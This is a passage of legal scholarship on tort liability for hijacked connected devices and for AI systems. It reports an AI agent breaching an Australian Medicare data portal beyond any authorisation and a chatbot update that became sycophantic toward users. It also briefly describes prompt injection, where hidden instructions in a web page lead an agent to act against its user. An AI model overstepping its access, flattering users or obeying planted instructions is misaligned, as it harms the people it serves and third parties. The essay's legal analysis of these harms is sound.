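A company that made 5,000 of the hijacked devices would owe $500,000, which may be worth suing for. A company that made 200 would owe $20,000, probably less than the shop would spend on expert witnesses. If the shop could identify the makers of only a third of the devices, as researchers could with Mirai, it would have no known maker to sue for about $6.7 million of its loss. If owners who never changed their passwords bore half the blame, each maker's share would halve, and the shop would have to pursue owners around the world for the other $50 per device.

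Causation is also a problem. Without the first company's 5,000 devices, the attackers would still have had 95,000, which might well have been enough. Almost every maker could therefore argue that the site would have gone down even without its products. Courts sometimes ask instead whether a defendant's contribution was a substantial factor in the harm, but it's unclear whether 5 percent is substantial. Some states also allow joint and several liability, under which the shop could collect the full $10 million from one liable maker, even if that maker produced only 5 percent of the devices.

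Heverly considers the same problem for the owners of hijacked systems, and would sort them by how much computing and network power they control. Large operators would have a duty to prevent attacks from their systems, while owners of small ones would have a duty only if their equipment played a significant part in the damage. The owner of a single camera would therefore almost never pay. He accepts that victims would go partly uncompensated, and thinks this would encourage them to keep improving their own defences. The approach could be adapted to makers by sorting them by how many insecure devices they sold.

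The password was still worth fixing on the same invented numbers. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. If one camera in ten ends up in such an attack, the expected damage is $10 per camera, and a unique password should cost far less than that. A precaution can therefore be worthwhile even when the damage is spread so thinly that nobody can profitably sue.

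### Makers in other countries

Some of the devices Mirai infected contained parts from Hangzhou XiongMai Technology, a Chinese company that supplied circuit boards and software for cameras and recorders sold under other brands. A component maker can be liable if its component is defective, and a board with a fixed password arguably is defective. But an American court can hear the case only if the company has enough connection with the state where the plaintiff sues.

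In *Asahi Metal Industry v. Superior Court* (1987), the Supreme Court held that California could not hear a Taiwanese company's claim against a Japanese maker of tyre valves, although the valves regularly reached the state inside other companies' products. XiongMai could make a similar argument. A brand that sells its own cameras in a state is easier to sue there after *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana* (2021), which allowed suits over local accidents involving cars that Ford had first sold elsewhere. But many of the cameras that attacked an American website were in Brazil, Colombia or Vietnam, and their maker would argue that its American sales had nothing to do with the attack.

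Peck argues that courts should reconsider these rules for connected products, because makers keep monitoring and updating the products wherever they are. This would help more against a company like Tesla than against a supplier that lost all contact with its boards when they left the factory. The shop could instead sue an American importer or retailer, since product liability extends to distributors, but a small importer might not be able to pay.

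### What courts have decided

The best-known American ruling on a hackable device concerned the Jeep that researchers took over in 2015. Owners of Chrysler vehicles with the same entertainment system sued on behalf of all buyers and lessees, claiming they had paid too much for cars with a security flaw. In *Click Here to Sue Everybody*, Robinson (2020) hoped the case would become a model for class actions against makers of all kinds of insecure devices.

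In *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022), as published by Justia, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of vehicle owners' suit because they had produced no evidence that they overpaid. The manufacturer had fixed a security flaw with a free update, and nobody had hacked any of the other vehicles. The court did not decide whether the flaw was a defect or whether a maker is liable for a hacker's crime.

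In 2017 the US Federal Trade Commission sued D-Link, a maker of routers and cameras, over security flaws that included a fixed username and password in some camera software. A federal judge dismissed the claim of unfair practices because the agency had not alleged that any consumer had been harmed, but let claims of deception proceed. D-Link settled in 2019 and agreed to run a security programme.

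Both suits were about harm to customers, so neither tested the kind of claim Butler expected insecure devices to produce, one by a stranger whom a botnet had attacked. In the Harvard Law Record's *Rebooting Cybertorts For The Internet of Things*, Rustad and Koenig admit they were wrong to predict in 2002 that new torts would develop to protect consumers online. They blame one-sided contracts, compulsory arbitration and a federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post. The contracts and arbitration clauses would not stop Mirai's victims from suing, because the victims never signed them.

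### Rules set before anyone is hurt

Legislatures can require better security without waiting for someone to prove a loss. *Hacking the Internet of Things* (Beale and Berris, 2018) similarly argues that criminal law does too little to prevent attacks because it punishes hackers only after the fact. California, the United Kingdom and the European Union have all passed laws that address the default passwords Mirai used to break into devices.

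| Law | What makers must do | Who enforces it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB-327 | Provide reasonable security features. A device that can be reached from outside the local network satisfies this if it has its own password or makes the user set a new one before first use. | The state attorney general and local government lawyers. It gives victims no right to sue. | In force since January 2020 |
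| UK product security regime | Avoid universal default passwords, publish a contact for reporting flaws, and state how long security updates will last. | A national regulator, with fines of up to £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | In force since April 2024 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Design products to be secure by default, handle flaws throughout a support period, and report flaws that attackers are exploiting. | National authorities, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Reporting duties since September 2026; most other duties from December 2027 |

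These laws avoid most of the shop's difficulties. A regulator does not have to trace an attack to particular cameras, divide the loss or show that anyone suffered more than financial harm. The British and European laws also place duties on importers, so a regulator can act against the importer when the manufacturer is abroad. The European act requires makers to limit the harm their products do to services on other devices and networks, which is the kind of harm Mirai caused.

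Musser warns that fixed security rules can demand expensive work where the risk is low and too little where it is high. This is a fair objection to long checklists, but a ban on shared passwords is cheap and usually does some good. A password rule alone would not have stopped the variant that brought Mirai to its peak in November 2016, which got into routers through a software flaw. The European duty to fix flaws goes further than a ban on shared passwords.

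A duty to patch can also cause harm. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, created by Congress, proposed making companies liable for attacks through known flaws that they failed to patch within 90 days. Victims could have claimed financial losses above $75,000, with damages capped at 15 percent of the company's annual revenue. Musser objects that a company nearing the deadline might rush out a bad patch that harmed its customers more than the original flaw was likely to. Regulators can create the same pressure if they punish slow patches more readily than faulty ones.

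None of the three laws provides compensation for an attack's victims. In Europe, other laws cover compensation, including a new Product Liability Directive that member states must apply from December 9, 2026. The three laws also do little about old devices or devices sold in countries without such rules, and a botnet can include devices from anywhere. Aisuru grew to its present size while California's and Britain's rules were in force.

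The rules could still make some lawsuits easier. Several governments have banned selling devices with shared passwords, and competitors comply, so a company that sells such a camera today can hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable or that a safer design was impractical. That would help someone physically injured by a hijacked device, but the online shop would still have to overcome the economic-loss rule.

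## Applying the argument to autonomous and AI systems

Criminals used Mirai to make infected cameras attack websites. An autonomous system can also hurt people when nobody has given it a harmful command, which makes responsibility harder to assign. In "The Internet of Torts", Crootof discusses this problem for about two pages, using driverless vehicles as her example. She argues that technology shifts blame from a system's designers to whoever was nearest the accident.

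### Blaming the person nearest the accident

In November 2017, a delivery truck in Las Vegas backed into a driverless shuttle bus that had been in service for less than an hour. The shuttle detected the truck and stopped, but it did not back out of the way, and the truck grazed its front fender. The press report that Crootof quotes blamed the truck driver, and a city spokesman said the shuttle had done what it was supposed to do. Crootof accepts that the driver was partly responsible, but argues that he reasonably expected the vehicle behind him to move and that the designers could have planned for such a common situation.

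One report about a scraped fender is weak evidence, but federal investigators also focused on the people at the scene. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the truck driver's reversing and his expectation that the shuttle would stop farther away. It added that the shuttle's attendant had not been in a position to take manual control.

Crootof finds the same pattern in older technology. People often blamed drivers for early car accidents even when the steering had come loose, and courts tended to assume that the first users of a machine had accepted its risks. She worries that courts will now treat the person nearest an accident as an intervening cause, which would free the company that designed the system from liability.

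*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) addresses this problem for AI. Lawmakers often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in each decision. That person may have little real influence and still take the blame. The article calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the people who designed and bought it, at the operator's expense.

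The three authors think it can be fair to hold the human responsible, but only if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A doctor who can weigh a program's advice against other evidence may qualify, but a driver who gets control of a car back milliseconds before a crash does not. They accuse Tesla of handing back control this way, which lets Elon Musk claim that its Autopilot driver-assistance system was never on during an accident. Tesla's published safety statistics do count crashes in which Autopilot switched off up to five seconds before impact, so the accusation is unfair as a criticism of those figures. But a driver who gets so little warning still has no time to act.

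A jury can hold a manufacturer partly responsible for a crash even when the driver was also at fault. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and looked for it. The car ran through an intersection and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a federal jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

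The jury put more of the blame on McGee, the driver, with some justification, since he could have watched the road. But it also held Tesla responsible as the car's designer. The victims won without needing any of Crootof's reforms. They were bystanders with bodily injuries, so Tesla had no contract to use against them, and they relied on ordinary claims of defective design and inadequate warning.

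### Strict liability for autonomous weapons

In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) had already proposed a stricter rule for weapons that select and attack targets without human direction. She imagines such a weapon sinking a cruise ship. A war crime requires someone to have acted intentionally or recklessly, so there may be nobody to convict. Negligence law would not help much either, because it would be nearly impossible to prove that a particular programmer, manufacturer or commander had been careless.

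Crootof therefore argues that a state should be strictly liable for the autonomous weapons it uses, because it decides whether to use them and can afford to compensate the victims. Strict liability also covers cases that negligence misses, since a state could take every reasonable precaution with a weapon it had no good reason to use.

Her main historical example is the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had labelled the airliner as a fighter. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting fault, which supports her view that states will sometimes pay if they do not have to accept moral blame. The case is weaker evidence that autonomy makes fault impossible to prove, because the crew authorised the attack despite data suggesting that the plane was no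 threat, and a court could have examined whether they were careless.

In a second article with the same main title, Crootof (2022) extends her concern to all lawful but unintended harm to civilians in war. In her view, victims of such harm go uncompensated whether or not the weapon is autonomous.

The argument for holding states strictly liable for autonomous weapons rests on the unusual danger of sending them into battle, so it does not extend to civilian uses of AI that lack such danger, such as sorting invoices. *Just Strict Liability* makes a parallel argument that applies more broadly. It treats handing a task to AI as a wrong to the few people whom the technology will inevitably injure, even if the decision benefits most people, so whoever delegated the task should pay without proof of carelessness.

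### When the provider changes or withdraws the system

An AI system can cause harm because its provider changed it, because an outsider took control of it, or because it acted harmfully without either. Crootof's proposals best fit the first case, since it is corporate remote interference with an AI system instead of a connected device.

Suppose a hospital uses a program that looks for brain haemorrhages on scans, and the provider replaces the underlying model with one that misses more of them. The doctors rely on the program, so they take less care over scans it has passed. In a comparable smoke alarm case that Crootof cites, *Butler v. Pittway* (1985), a federal appeals court reasoned that people who trust an alarm may be caught unprepared when it fails. The duty she proposes, to interfere only when it is reasonably safe, would require the provider to test the new model first. The concept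 of an interference defect would also apply, because the program was safe when the hospital bought it. Advance notice would let the hospital run its own tests.

Many changes to AI systems cause less tangible harm. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the chatbot had become too eager to agree with its users. Crootof's proposed duty covers physical injury and property damage, so it would not help a user who suffered only distress. Her proposal to treat some companies as fiduciaries might cover more cases. She suggests a duty of loyalty could forbid a company from weakening a device to sell more devices. The same duty could apply to a provider that made an old AI model worse to push customers toward a new one, although she would reserve fiduciary status for devices that people depend on for their safety.

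Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024) makes a similar argument about AI products generally. Contract terms and the developer's distance from the injury make it harder for victims to recover damages, so Tschider would shift liability from the people using the system to those who made the choices behind it.

### When an outsider takes control

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by using other software, such as a browser or an email account. An attacker can try to control the agent without guessing a password, by hiding instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. The agent may follow those instructions as if they came from its user.

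Crootof's wider definition of an interference defect would cover this kind of hijacking. Her broader approach to causation might too, at least when the victim is the agent's own user. A stranger harmed by the agent would be in much the same position as Mirai's victims, with a reasonable claim for bodily injury but a weak one for lost money.

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 involved a hijacked AI tool, but it fits this pattern only partly. Greig's *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (2026) reports that the hackers compromised an engineer's computer in September through a fake job interview, for which the engineer downloaded an assignment containing malicious code. By October 20 they were moving on to other employees' computers, and they later used stolen credentials to start the transfers. Binance listed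 "compromised internal AI tooling" among their methods. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the AI tools helped the attackers reach the computers of engineers who worked on Binance's wallets.

This account does not establish that the hackers used planted instructions. They may have taken over the tool through the computers they already controlled. The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element was the victim's own AI.

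Binance is an awkward plaintiff because it owns the tool and can hardly sue itself. If an outside company supplied part of the tool, their contract would probably limit that company's liability. Crootof wants courts to distrust such clauses when they cover physical harm, but Binance lost only money.

Binance's customers would have a more natural claim, because they had entrusted it with their assets. They could argue that Binance failed to take reasonable care of those assets, without proving that an AI tool was a defective product. Crootof's fiduciary proposal fits this relationship most closely, although she designed it for devices such as pacemakers. Any remaining losses may be small, since Binance said it had replenished 98 percent of the affected token assets by October 31.

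### When the system acts harmfully by itself

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for Australian Medicare data. Information Age reported in November that the government did not learn of the breach until September, and that the prime minister considered its direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. If nobody outside OpenAI directed the agent to do this, Crootof's proposals for connected devices are of little use here, because there was no harmful update or hijacker and the Australian government was not relying on OpenAI to keep a device working.

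Strict liability of the kind Crootof proposes for weapons would fit better, because Australia would not have to show what OpenAI did wrong. But Australia would still have to show a loss that the law compensates. A breach of privacy and the cost of an investigation are very different from the deaths that concern Crootof in "War Torts".

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan makes another parallel argument that fits more closely. He would expand negligence to cover economic or emotional injury when an AI model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong, such as breaking into a government system, which would be a crime if a person did it deliberately.

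He would also add a malfunction doctrine to negligence law. In product liability, this doctrine lets a court infer a defect from an accident that ordinarily would not happen without one. A victim whose new car bursts into flames may not have to identify the faulty part. Under an equivalent doctrine for AI, victims would not have to find the mistake in a model's training.

Courts would still have to decide whether the harm was foreseeable. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that a developer cannot predict which false statement a language model will produce, and that a user cannot predict which steps an agent will take to carry out a vague instruction. Some scholars reply that courts can ask more generally whether a developer could foresee that some of its agents would misbehave, even if it could not foresee how. The court that held an inn liable for an arsonist's fire reasoned similarly.

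*Acting with AI* accepts that the reply helps to establish a duty of care but does not accept that it settles how to divide fault between a developer and a user. *Benavides* shows that a jury can divide fault between one driver and one manufacturer. But an AI agent may use one company's model inside another company's software while following a customer's instructions, and evidence of what each contributed will often be much harder to obtain.

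### Is AI a product in American law?

Strict product liability applies only to products, and American courts have usually treated software as a service or as information. Berbari and Laws explain that courts traditionally limited product liability to tangible goods. This is less of a problem for someone suing over a Tesla, which is obviously a product, than for someone suing over a chatbot.

The leading chatbot case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) places it among a growing number of suits over injuries that people blame on AI. Megan Garcia sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the company's chatbots. A federal judge in Florida let her product-liability claims proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed.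 The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so neither a jury nor an appeals court decided whether the design was defective.

The proposed AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the threshold question by treating AI systems as products nationwide. According to AI Standard of Care's *AI Product Liability*, the bill would create a right to sue AI companies in federal court within four years and ban contract terms that waive or limit the companies' liability. That ban goes further than Crootof's presumption against such terms, which a company could try to rebut. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

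### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It does not treat information as a product, however, so separating a chatbot's design from what it tells people may be as difficult under the directive as it was in *Garcia*.

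Several of its rules resemble changes that Crootof wants:

- **Updates.** A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that it introduces through an update after the sale. It can also be liable if a product becomes unsafe because it failed to supply a necessary update. Both rules apply only while the matter is within its control, so an owner who ignores an available update may have no claim.
- **Security flaws.** Courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product is defective, as well as its ability to learn after it goes on sale.
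- **Crimes by outsiders.** A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability because a hacker's act contributed to the damage, provided that a defect in the product did so too.
- **Contracts.** A manufacturer cannot exclude or limit its liability by contract.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Courts must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage, which is close to the rule Ramakrishnan wants. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

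The rules on damage are much narrower. People can recover for death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. They cannot recover for property used only for professional purposes or for data used professionally. Companies and governments cannot claim under the directive.

The directive would therefore help the driver whose car a hacker crashed, and probably the hospital patient whose haemorrhage the updated program missed. Binance would have to rely on other laws, as would a government whose portal an agent had breached or a company that lost its online sales because of Mirai.

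### No password to change

A camera maker can replace a shared password without changing anything else about the camera. Nobody can correct a large AI model that precisely, because its behaviour comes from training, and further training that suppresses a harmful behaviour in one situation may leave it intact in another. A victim may therefore struggle to propose a reasonable alternative design.

But a developer can make the design safer without improving the model, by limiting which systems an agent may enter, requiring a person to approve large payments, and making the agent's access easy to withdraw. After the theft, Binance tightened the controls on its devices and wallets. It also admitted that it had lost valuable time working out how to revoke access during the attack. A court could judge precautions like these without understanding how a model works.

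Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, similarly think that courts can often deal with opaque AI by asking whether the company acted reasonably or whether the design was defective. They oppose classifying all AI systems as products or all of them as services. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, argues that product liability can handle systems that continue to learn. She takes as a model the regulation of medical products, where lawsuits can reveal dangers to regulators after a product is on sale.

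These replies answer the objection that AI is too mysterious for tort law. They do not help someone injured by a system that was as safe as its developer could reasonably make it. That person could recover only under strict liability, not under negligence or the usual tests for a design defect.

### Models that anyone can download

Crootof bases her proposals on a company's continuing connection to its devices. The developer of a downloadable AI model gives up that connection, because once people have copies, the developer cannot recall them, update them or stop someone from removing their safeguards.

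She notes that even strong critics of a duty to update products after sale accept one when the danger is too great for a warning to be enough, the manufacturer can find the users, and it can regain control of the product. A downloadable model may well meet the first condition, but it usually fails the other two.

Releasing a model with no way to correct it is arguably a design choice, like selling a camera that nobody can patch. The comparison is only partly fair, because buyers gained nothing from the camera's lack of updates, whereas many people choose a downloadable model because its developer cannot change it or take it away. That protects them from the remote interference that worries Crootof. A better rule might base liability on how dangerous the model was at release and what tests the developer had run.

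The European directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds an open-source model into a product it sells can still be liable for the product, but that doesn't help someone hurt by a criminal who runs the model at home. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, discusses no-fault compensation schemes, which could pay victims without identifying who was at fault. Such a scheme would still need funding, which would be hard to get from a developer that earned nothing from its model.

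### Discouraging useful updates

A developer that fears being sued over an update may withhold it. The public would lose most when the update fixed a dangerous flaw. Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI can also benefit people who do not pay for it. This makes the problem worse, because the developer would bear the cost of a harmful update but receive only part of the value of a good one. He favours targeted refinements to existing law.

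An update that makes a model more cautious can also cause harm. Gringras argues that an AI system that withholds medical information from patients to avoid liability may create liability instead if the missing information leads to an injury.

Crootof's lower standard of care for well-meant updates is meant to prevent this, and she wants judges to limit causation where liability would deter too much. She also describes her duty not to interfere dangerously as the mirror image of a duty to update. A company that faces both duties cannot avoid liability by doing nothing. The European directive works roughly this way, since a manufacturer can be liable for a bad update or for failing to supply a necessary one.

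This still leaves the problem of rushed updates, which Musser raised in discussing deadlines for security patches. Haykel describes another approach, in which companies receive some immunity in return for measures such as outside audits and public disclosures. This could protect a developer that had an independent group test an update before release. The approach would depend on the quality of the tests, and a patient injured by an update that passed them might receive no compensation.
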